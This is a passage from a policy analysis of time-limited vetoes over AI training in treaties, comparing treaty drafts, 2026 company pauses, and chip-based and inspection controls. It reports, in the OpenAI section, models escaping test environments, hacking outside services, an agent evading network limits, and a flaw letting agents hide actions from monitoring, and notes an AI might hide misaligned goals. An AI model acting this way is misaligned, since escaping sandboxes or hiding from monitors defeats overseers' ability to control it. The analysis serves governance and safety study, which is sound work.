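| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low | 8 | 21 |
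| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low | 7 | 18 |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low | 8 | 23 |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium | – | – |

The fixed date ranks first when all criteria have equal weight, but progress in preparedness scores well above it when accuracy has the most weight. The numbers are crude and the grades are one researcher's judgement, but they show that the ranking depends heavily on how the criteria are prioritised.

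Finke bases that order on the assumption that governments would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He expects states with weaker fears to care more about sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. A government that signs reluctantly is therefore likely to want a fixed expiry date, while a badly frightened one is likely to want expiry to depend on a test.

To test preparedness, a council of experts could estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, the next 25 years with and without the agreement. But governments may weigh the dangers differently from the council, and some may resent having to follow its answer. The council could instead judge whether narrower problems have been solved, as mathematicians do with famous conjectures. However, there is no agreed list yet of problems whose solution would make advanced AI safe.

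One of Finke's examples shows how a test can mislead. Developers paid testers to try to make a protected AI system produce harmful output. In a combined 3,000 hours, no tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had accepted the first result would have relaxed its limits because of a safeguard that soon failed.

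A state could manipulate other conditions. If the limits loosen only when AI causes few accidents or crimes, somebody who wants to keep the limits can cause some. Deliberate incidents would be easy to hide among the others, since the AI Risk Repository counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. If the limits end only once certain states have joined a global AI project, any of those states can prolong them by staying out, which would amount to a veto with no time limit even if the text didn't call it one.

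Finke gives having no condition for relaxing the limits a medium grade for accuracy, because everyone would have to agree that the danger had passed. This seems generous because, as he notes, the limits could continue after the risks had been dealt with, and a rival that benefited from the limits would have no reason to admit that AI had become safe.

### A pause of one month

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a much shorter halt. The United States would promise to pause frontier development for one month at the start of an "intelligence explosion", and to hold a convention on how to govern what comes next. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI greatly speeds up technological development, including the development of AI itself. A panel of experts would decide when it had begun, using technical benchmarks and economic indicators as guidelines.

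Other countries could send delegates if they also paused and let others verify the pause. They would have a say, but the United States would probably make the final decisions. The delegates would draft treaties on limits to AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital beings, among other subjects. The convention could be extended if they needed more time.

The proposal does not specify who could extend the pause. Since the pause depends on an American promise, the American government would presumably decide, and training could resume after a month unless it extended the pause. The other delegates could ask for more time but could not require it.

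Washington's willingness to agree depends partly on who else has stopped. If the US leads China by seven months and China keeps training, the first month of a pause uses up a seventh of the lead. After three months, four months of lead remain, so a fourth month of pause would use up a quarter of that. Each further extension is therefore harder to justify. If China pauses too, this problem mostly disappears. Forethought concedes that even one month may be too long if the lead is small.

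A month is also very short for so many treaties. Negotiators tend to settle just before a deadline, and the other delegates would know that the United States could let the pause end. Forethought expects governments to do much of the work beforehand, as the drafters of national constitutions often do. The plan might be worth having for that reason alone, since researchers and officials can prepare for a convention they know is coming.

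Forethought considers regulating each of these subjects now the most compelling alternative, but argues that negotiators will understand the situation better later and will have more capable AI to help them. Another objection is that the resulting treaties would not bind the United States, which might soon be powerful enough to ignore them. Forethought answers that the country may choose to comply anyway, or that the treaties could include guarantees, such as a commitment to develop AI jointly from then on. The guarantees seem more useful, provided they take effect before the pause ends.

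A commenter on the proposal raised the opposite problem, that governments that do not believe in an intelligence explosion might promise a great deal because they expect never to have to deliver it. They would then have a strong reason to dispute the panel's finding that the time had come to keep their promises.

### An interim project to build AI jointly

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project.

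The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, so it could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model or release its weights, would need the support of two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders. The United States could block these decisions alone, because the other members would have at most 48 percent of the votes, and so could any four of the nine founders together. The proposal's voting rules set no time limit on either block.

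The whole arrangement would be temporary. Its members would have to make "definitive arrangements" within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. If they developed AGI in 2043, for example, they would have only two years.

The 2045 deadline avoids a weakness of the second balloon declaration, which was to last until a conference that never met. A committee of experts would decide, if necessary, whether the project had achieved AGI, and members who liked the interim terms could prolong that argument, though not beyond 2045. But the clause has no rule for what applies if the members miss the deadline for the new arrangements.

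Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first terms should be temporary because the first project to build AGI might become powerful enough to be a de facto world government. Designing a good world government is very hard, and people would do it better after more thought and with help from advanced AI. The note therefore favours a binding agreement to renegotiate after a certain number of years, and cites Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, as a precedent.

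Intelsat began in August 1964 under interim agreements. The United States and a small group of mostly Western countries wanted to start a satellite network before settling how a permanent organisation would work. Comsat, the company that represented the United States, held about 61 percent of the shares and votes at first and also managed the system. The interim agreement set 1 January 1970 as the target for permanent terms, but the interim terms would stay in force until permanent ones replaced them.

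The members began negotiating in Washington in February 1969, and the permanent agreement was ready for signature in August 1971. It took effect on 12 February 1973, a little over three years late. The interim terms continued by default in the meantime, which kept the satellites working but also preserved Comsat's privileged position.

Even so, power did change hands when the interim period ended. Under the permanent agreement, no member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes on the board of governors. By then Intelsat had about 80 member countries, and the United States needed them because an international telephone call requires a partner at the other end.

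The United States might not need its partners after building AGI. Forethought itself thinks the first project to build AGI might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army quickly and stop rivals from catching up. The other founders would still have shut-off switches for the project's data centres, but the United States, with most of the votes, might no longer depend on them for money, workers or equipment. The interim period could therefore change the bargaining power that Koremenos's model holds constant.

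A three-year delay would also matter more than it did for satellites. If the members developed AGI in 2032 and missed their deadline by as long as Intelsat did, the interim terms would last until 2040. According to Forethought, the project could have settled much of the world's future by then.

### The terms side by side

The table compares the drafts. For Forethought's joint project, it covers the voting rules and the interim clause.

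| Draft | Term | Who can block, and for how long | Default at expiry | Renewal rule | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Unlimited; review every three years | The United States or China, without limit | No expiry; the halt continues | None needed; the council must agree to lift the halt | Twelve months' notice and surrender of chip clusters |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Unlimited | The regulator, for 30 days and any number of extensions | A run may start if the regulator stays silent | The regulator extends its own review | Twelve months' notice and surrender of chip clusters |
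| Finke | Five years | Any party can block the relaxation conditions or an extension | Probably a lapse | The parties must agree, for two more years | Four months' notice after extraordinary events |
| Forethought's pause | One month | The United States can refuse an extension | Training may resume | Probably the United States alone | None needed for a voluntary pause |
| Forethought's joint project | Five years after AGI or until 2045 | The United States, or any four founders, on major decisions, without limit | Not stated | Not stated | Not covered by the interim clause |

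The drafts differ most in which government benefits if nobody acts. The MIRI paper favors a government that wants to stop a training run, while Forethought's one-month pause, and probably Finke's plan, favor a government that wants to start one. The government that expects to train the largest models therefore has good reason to prefer a draft that lets training start if nobody acts.

A state that wanted a six-month veto would have to write most of the clause from scratch. The emergency rule in the MIRI paper is probably the best starting point, because it lets one official act immediately and makes the measure lapse unless both leading governments approve it. Drafters would have to give that power to a state, bar the state from repeating the same objection, and remove the inspectors' unlimited right to refuse approval. If that right remained, the state would not need a temporary veto.

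## Pauses and postponed rules in AI so far

AI developers and governments have already set time limits on AI without a treaty. In nearly every case, whoever imposed the limit could also lift it. State B, by contrast, would be delaying a rival.

### Six months in 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked all AI developers in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused to pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

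Some critics of the six-month pause expected it to be extended, since the letter set a minimum length but no maximum, and no test for when training could safely resume. Yudkowsky, by contrast, did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

No major developer paused, so nobody learned what would have happened once the six months ended. Google announced in May 2023 that it was training its Gemini model, and Musk's new company, xAI, released its first model that November. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in May 2023 that his company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. This was close to what the letter asked for, but he had not agreed to its request and could change his plans at any time.

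### Europe moves its own deadline

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the rules on "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, giving companies two years to prepare. The rules for AI in products that EU law already regulated, such as medical devices, were due to apply a year later.

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the EU's AI Act. The European Commission publicly ruled out a delay, but that November it proposed one because the technical standards companies needed to comply were behind schedule.

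The Commission first proposed that the duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards and other guidance were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. In the final law, known as the Omnibus, legislators dropped the need for confirmation and made those two deadlines the start dates. Companies therefore know when the duties will start, but the standards might not be ready by then.

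The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun. The approaching date put pressure on legislators because the duties would apply by default, and holding out for a better text risked leaving companies with rules they did not yet know how to follow. The deadline also made the bill a convenient place to add a ban, starting in December 2026, on using AI to make non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

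The EU postponed the deadline by 16 months for most high-risk systems and by 12 months for regulated products. Parliament and a qualified majority of governments had to agree, so no single government could have obtained or prevented the delay alone, whereas one government can trigger a suspension under the EU's emergency brake. Parliament and the governments could postpone the duties again in the same way. If the standards are still unfinished in late 2027, companies will have the same argument for more time that they had in 2025.

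### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped this promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages such risks. Under the new version, it would hold back development on its own only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

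The argument is reasonable, but it was just as true in 2023. Since then, competition had become fiercer and the models much more capable, so the company was more likely to have to keep its promise. A government that promises to stop training once AI reaches some level of danger could also be tempted to go back on its promise as that level gets closer.

### OpenAI stops and restarts

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might be dangerously good at hacking.

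On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the length of the pause but doesn't indicate that the company had set an end date in advance. Smaller training runs continued, but the largest planned run remained on hold until OpenAI had more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model would behave as intended and accept human oversight.

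OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the company's threshold for critical hacking ability.

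The second pause began after 20 September, when an AI agent that was supposed to work offline got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the agent by hand two and a half hours after an alert. In August, OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause suspicious activity if they could not rule out a problem within 30 minutes.

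OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It decided not to resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, in which testers try to break a system's defences. Training resumed on 1 October, after what The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes as an 11-day pause.

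During the red-teaming, OpenAI's own agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. The company fixed these flaws before it resumed training, but it told the public only on 23 October, three weeks after the restart. On 22 October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses from a separate review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

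If state A had paused under a treaty, state B would probably have wanted the outside evaluators to check the repairs before A restarted. Checking them would have been safer, but it would also have given B a reason to keep asking for more checks.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic also stopped some work in the summer. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and closed its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Some environments were still closed then.

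Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next model became widely known on 30 November, when Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as a sequel to the one he wrote in September. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the decision.

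Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in the race between developers. StanislavKrym quotes him as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese models.

techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* is more sceptical. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, nobody outside will see the run begin, and the company alone decides when it is ready. Anthropic also released new models on 9 November, so its customers lost little. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the essay, although index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

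The delay itself was probably real. Anthropic had already disclosed it on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement can lead to legal action. But outsiders cannot use the prospectus to check the dates, which they would need to do if a treaty depended on those dates.

Anthropic has also started a shorter waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety, alignment and security research are exempt, so the company has to decide which projects qualify, and some will plausibly advance both safety and capabilities. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

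His legislative proposals also include outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The evaluators could at least confirm when a run started. A statutory wait would be much closer to a time-limited veto than anything the companies have done so far, because the developer could not shorten it. It would still differ from a veto because no competitor could start or extend it.

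### A date or a condition

The table compares the main cases.

| Pause or postponement | What was meant to end it | Who decided | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter of 2023 | At least six months, with shared safety rules | The developers | No major developer paused |
| EU high-risk duties | Dates in the law | EU legislators | They moved the dates by 16 and 12 months |
| OpenAI's largest run, August 2026 | More evidence of alignment | OpenAI | It started the run on 28 August |
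| OpenAI's September pause | A confirmed repair and more red-teaming | OpenAI | It resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, for better security and alignment | Anthropic | The delay was due to last until January 2027 |

No company in these cases announced a fixed end date for its pause in advance. OpenAI appears to have reported its two-week pause after the fact, and Anthropic gave only a minimum length. The EU had fixed dates for its rules but moved the dates before they arrived.

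The conditional AI pauses ended quickly, unlike the whaling ban, probably because those judging the conditions had different incentives. Opponents of whaling lost little by waiting, whereas OpenAI judged its own repairs and fell further behind its competitors every week it waited.

In the earlier calculation, A lost 6 a month from a delay, while B lost 2 a month from a block that the treaty allowed. Suppose more safety work is worth 4 a month to whoever is deciding. A would resume training immediately because it would lose more than it gained by waiting, while B would keep the block because it would gain more than it lost. The same safety test could therefore end a pause too soon if A applies it and too late if B does.

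Developers bound by a shared condition would also need a shared way to measure whether it had been met. In late November, OpenAI proposed common limits on AI capabilities that could rise as confidence in safety methods grew, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This is a relaxation condition in Finke's sense. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the test for the first limit would focus on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

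OpenAI suggests defining the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code. B could fairly refuse to rely on such scores, but it could also use their flaws as an excuse.

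OpenAI complained that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other developers kept comparable standards. A treaty could reduce that problem by making every developer stop, but the company pauses don't show whether a developer would obey a rival government's order to stop. They also don't show whether that government would lift the order on time, because nobody outside the companies could prolong these pauses. The EU's postponement is limited as evidence in the same way, because European legislators were relaxing their own rules for companies that wanted more time, and nobody was using the delay to hold back a foreign competitor.

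### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In his first essay, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for "an extra year or two" before the most powerful systems arrive. The United States could hardly take that long alone. Even President Trump, who claims a larger lead over China than most analysts do, put the US lead at a year to 18 months and said that some people put it at two years.

Trump gave these figures after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, but reached the opposite conclusion to Amodei. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it wanted to stay ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A government that believes it is this far ahead could accept a short pause more easily than one level with its rival, but it also has more to lose from a long one.

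The two governments did agree to hold a dialogue on AI, with a meeting by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz points out that it was not clear which incidents would qualify. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely example was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. He said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report such incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit might have achieved about as much as relations between the two countries allowed.

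Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, listed fairly modest aims, none of which would limit training: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and setting up the incident channel (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

Afterwards, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But VOA found no mention of this in the written statements from the talks. Trump announced that he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails", a notable change from September. He did not say what these would require or when the two sides would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).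 It is also unclear whether the dialogue the governments had promised in September held its own formal session.

The two governments are willing to use short time limits elsewhere. In September, they extended their trade truce by two months. Each extension needs both sides' agreement, so neither government alone could use one to hold the other back.

American controls on chip sales are closer to B's veto. The United States restricts China's access to the most advanced chips and allows some sales, such as Nvidia's H200, under licence. China has no vote on how long these controls last. In November, Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, though he acknowledged that China would then make its own. If the United States were the blocking state in an AI treaty, it could keep refusing these licences after its six-month veto expired, unless the treaty also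 covered chip sales.

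## Whether a limited veto could work for AI training and deployment

No published draft gives one state a veto that expires, so judging whether one would work requires an invented clause. The following is only an illustration:

1. A party gives notice of any training run above a set size, naming the developer, the data centres and the planned computation.
2. Another party may stop the run for six months by filing a written objection with reasons. It may do this once.
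3. A panel of experts reports on the objection by the end of month four.
4. The run may start after six months unless two thirds of the parties vote to keep it stopped for another six.

If B objects on 1 March, the panel reports by the end of June, the parties have July and August to vote, and A may start training on 1 September.

### Changing one part at a time

The table changes one part of the clause in each row and assumes a treaty with nine parties, where two thirds means six votes.

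| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Three months instead of six | A loses less time, but the panel has only about two months |
| Twelve months instead of six | The delay exceeds most estimates of the American lead over China |
| Each party may object in turn | The other eight parties could delay one run for four years |
| No reasons needed | The panel has nothing to examine, and B can object just to gain something in another dispute |
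| No deadline for the panel | The parties may have to vote before it reports |
| A simple majority can prolong the block | Five votes are enough instead of six |
| The run stays stopped unless two thirds vote to release it | Any four parties can hold it up indefinitely |

The voting rule works quite differently in treaties with few parties. With three parties, B and one ally could keep renewing the block. With two parties, a two-thirds vote requires both, and A will not vote to prolong a block on its own run. A treaty between only the United States and China would therefore let B block the run for only six months, however alarming the panel's report. If the default were reversed, B alone could stop the run permanently.

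Drafters could also forbid B's own developers to start a run of the same size while the block lasts. Otherwise B could object simply to let its companies catch up. The ban would work like the penalty for using an escape clause in Rosendorff and Milner's model. It would not restrain a state with no frontier developers, which would give up nothing by objecting.

### What six months is worth

Suppose the length of task that the best AI systems can complete doubles every four months. In six months it would double 1.5 times, growing by a factor of about 2.8. If the best systems can now handle tasks that take a person 10 hours, developers who keep working will have systems that can handle 28-hour tasks by the time A may start. The factor would be 1.8 with a doubling time of seven months, and 4 with three months.

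If five parties objected one after another, the delay would be 30 months, or 7.5 doublings. Task length would grow by a factor of about 181 in that time, from 10 hours to roughly a year of full-time work. The treaty could prevent this by giving all parties the same 30 days after the notice to object, and by setting a single six-month delay that starts with the first objection, however many parties object.

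A six-month veto would last almost as long as the American lead over China on several estimates. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the lead at six and a half months, so about two weeks of it would remain after the veto if Chinese developers kept their usual pace. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lead could widen to nine months, which would leave three. President Trump has claimed a lead of at least a year, which would leave six months or more.

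These subtractions may exaggerate the danger, because Chinese developers learn partly from American ones, such as by training on the output of American models and copying methods that American companies have already tested. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not do this. For that reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, prefer to ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. If Chinese developers advanced at half their usual pace while the Americans waited, a lead of six and a half months would shrink to three and a half.

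A veto is most dangerous to the leader when its nearest rival has not signed the agreement. If B were an American ally and China had not signed, each of B's objections would help China. If China had signed, the next developer outside the agreement would be much further behind. Scher and colleagues think that a halt by the United States and China, without global enforcement, might last a couple of years before another country caught up. One six-month veto would use a quarter of a two-year margin, and five in succession would exceed it by six months.

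It is also unclear how large a lead would make Washington comfortable. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people there and got no clear answer. An American government could therefore reject a six-month veto at almost any lead by arguing that the lead was still too small.

### Chips, data and better methods

Besides buying chips during the block, A's developers could collect data, have existing models write practice problems, and test new methods in runs too small for the treaty to cover. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computation used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. If A's supply of chips grows at that rate, its run in month seven could be twice as large as the one B stopped.

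Better methods would add to this. If they halve the computation needed for a given result every eight months, a run with twice the computation and methods six months newer would be equivalent to using about 3.4 times the original computation. B's delay would have led to a larger run than the one it objected to, and the panel would have reported on plans that A had since abandoned.

The surge would be much worse after a long halt. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, whose *Plan A* proposes an American–Chinese deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he warned that if such a deal broke down, developers would resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. If computing power doubles every six months, it grows tenfold in about 20 months and a hundredfold in about 40. Kokotajlo wants the parties to respond to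 a collapse by destroying data centres built since the deal. That measure seems out of proportion to a six-month veto on a single training run.

The treaty could instead limit A to the run size stated in its notice. A would then lose the full six months, so it would probably declare a larger run than it needed. A could also give notice early. If it announces a run half a year before its chips arrive and the other parties have 30 days to object, most of B's six months will pass while A is still building. The veto would then work more like compulsory advance notice. B would lose most of the delay but keep the review, which may be a fair exchange if B's concern is safety.

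### Renamed and altered runs

Both states could gain by disputing which run the veto covers. A could cancel the named run and announce a slightly smaller one the next day, split the work between several sites, or continue training an older model. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers to report their own computation. None of the three has an independent way to detect this kind of evasion. B could use any change in A's plans to claim a second objection.

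A broad definition would deal with both problems. For example, it could count any later run by the same developer as the same run unless the later run used more than three times the named computation. A could not escape the block by changing the name, and B could not restart the block. A could still double the run during the delay, but would need a new review to more than triple it.

The multiple determines how much of the time B can block A. If the largest run A can afford doubles every six months, it triples in about nine and a half months. With a multiple of three, B could therefore use a new six-month veto every nine and a half months and block A's largest runs 63 percent of the time. With a multiple of ten, B would get a new veto about every 20 months and could block them 30 percent of the time, but A could then train a run nine times the size of the one the panel had examined.

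### What a panel can find out in four months

A panel could probably settle some questions in four months. It could test whether A's data centre protects the model's weights from theft, and whether staff can shut the run down quickly. If B objects to a fault of that kind, A can fix it and the delay will have been useful.

Other dangers may take far longer to assess. Kokotajlo points out that a capable AI system with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needed to, so a clean test result would not prove much. He thinks making a superhuman system safe will take more than a few months, and probably more than a year. The panel also has to assess a model that does not exist yet, so the best evidence about A's run may come from the run itself.

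One partial answer is to let the panel recommend training in stages. A could, for example, use up to a tenth of the planned computation and then stop while inspectors tested the result. The tests would produce evidence that neither side had in month four. B might still say that they proved nothing, but it would need to persuade two thirds of the parties.

If the panel reports that it does not know whether the run is safe, the default applies. A can go ahead under the illustrative clause but must keep waiting under the reversed version. This may be the panel's most common honest answer about the newest systems.

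### Deployment needs different rules

A veto over deployment would apply to a finished model, and the right default depends on what the developer wants to do with it.

| What A wants to do | What a later decision can undo | Default that seems to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model | Most of it, until training is complete | The block lapses |
| Use the model internally | Further use, but not what A has learned or built | The block lapses, but inspectors stay |
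| Sell access to the model | Further use by customers | The block lapses, perhaps after less than six months |
| Publish the weights | Nothing | The block continues unless two thirds approve |

A veto that covered only public release would leave A free to use the model to design its successor. ChinaTalk notes that delayed releases do not slow the growth of capabilities. Delaying release would also set the leader back less than delaying training, because rivals would have no new models to learn from. If American companies held their models for six months, Chinese companies would start learning from them roughly six months later, so the gap between them might hardly change. A should therefore accept a veto over release more readily than one over training, and B should value it less. Kokotajlo says it is dangerous for the public to know much less about AI than the companies that build it, and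 a long period of secret use would leave the public in that position.

A veto would be difficult to apply to internal use because inspectors would have to see what a company's own systems were doing. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes building AI agents that carry out a state's instructions but refuse any that would breach a named treaty. Such an agent might refuse to help start a blocked training run. But it would have to recognise the run even under a new name, and the paper lists the exploitation of loopholes among the main obstacles to agreements on AI.

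There is a good case for reversing the default when a developer wants to publish weights. A wrong approval is permanent, whereas the parties can reverse a wrong refusal later, and the developer can sell access in the meantime. However, China would probably see the rule as aimed at its own industry. 80,000 Hours observes that most of China's AI companies publish their best models, which has made those models popular worldwide.

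### Keys would have to expire too

Some researchers want to build the veto into AI chips. Aarne and Petrie describe the most detailed version in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). Each chip would sit in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor, which would let the chip run only computations that its current rules permit. Several major states would each hold a secret cryptographic key, and the processor would accept new rules only if all of those states had signed them. Each set of rules would expire after a period such as three months, and the chip would then lock unless it had received a new set.

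These chips would turn off by default, whereas the illustrative clause lets A train by default. Suppose that in month seven A's chips need newly signed rules before they will start the run. If B does not sign, A cannot train, even though B may be breaking the treaty. In the earlier calculation, B lost an extra *p* a month by blocking after its authorisation ended. Here *p* could be close to zero, because B can block by doing nothing.

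Aarne and Petrie recognise that one state could withhold its approval to force concessions from the others, so they would let a majority of the key holders extend the current rules. With three key holders, two could still combine against the third. If there are only two, a majority requires both, so the provision does not help. The treaty could instead let either state extend the rules alone, but then one might agree to stricter rules and secretly keep the old ones running in some of its data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest signing devices that would not approve two conflicting versions, but leave the details to further research.

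They also consider accepting the veto, on the grounds that all the major powers should have to consent to something this dangerous. Ordinary users would suffer less if the veto covered only chips for AI research, while other chips reverted to basic rules that let existing models run. This arrangement would amount to a continuing ban that any key holder could impose alone.

The veto would end in practice only if the chips stopped requiring B's signature on the same day the treaty did. B's objection could carry an expiry date that the processor checked against its own clock. After that date, the chip would run the named computation without B's signature, unless two thirds of the key holders had signed an extension. The states would have to install this rule before anyone objected, since B would have no reason to sign it afterwards. B must also be unable to obstruct routine updates. If rules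 expire every three months, A will need at least one renewal during the block, and B could use the renewal to lock the chips for a different reason.

Other shared controls need the same treatment. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that includes chip licences. A chip would stop once it had used its allowance of computation, unless somebody renewed its licence. A licence that covered only the named run would prevent a surge in month seven, but its issuer could also withhold it. In Forethought's joint project, each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them. Any four could therefore keep a model locked after a legal deadline had passed.

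### What inspectors can check in 2026

None of these chips is ready. Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Meters that count computation on the chip have no working prototypes yet. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to spread them widely enough. On that estimate, a programme starting in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

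Inspectors would have to rely on simpler methods until then. Cloud companies already record who uses which chips and for how long, and power meters show when a data centre is under heavy load. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy, but only in tests where nobody tried to deceive it. If 10 of a data centre's 1,000 jobs were training runs and the software misclassified 5 percent of each type, it would flag about 59 jobs, about 50 of them wrongly. B could treat each flagged job as grounds for another inspection.

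Checking that a declared site is switched off is much easier. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors with continuous access to a monitored site can always fall back on a complete shutdown, because the operator can cut the power from one point. But A would probably want to keep serving customers from the same data centre during the six months, and inspectors would then need the less reliable methods.

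Hidden sites are the larger gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues' figures imply that a site of that size could perform 10²⁴ operations, their proposed ceiling, in just over a day. In six months it could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶, sixteen times the level at which the EU presumes a model has high-impact capabilities.

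Kokotajlo's team is more optimistic. It estimates that about 99 percent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and it thinks a covert project using smuggled chips would fall behind the open ones. This may well be right for a race that lasts years, but it is less reassuring about a single hidden training run.

Newer methods could help with parts of the problem. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how to estimate a chip's location from the time it takes to answer trusted servers, but such checks only detect violations, and someone still has to act on them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for devices that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster of chips so that inspectors could check it later. Political progress is also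 limited. Washington and Beijing have not explained how they will carry out even their November understanding on military AI, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

A short veto gives A less reason to cheat than a long ban does, which makes it easier to verify in that respect. If A can train legally in month seven, it gains at most six months by cheating and risks losing the treaty. A hidden data centre becomes much more attractive if A expects never to get permission.

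### Should the restriction lapse or continue?

One argument for a lapse is that B is A's rival. If the block lasted until B was satisfied, A would have to trust its main competitor to admit that A's work was safe, and a leading state would probably refuse to sign on those terms.

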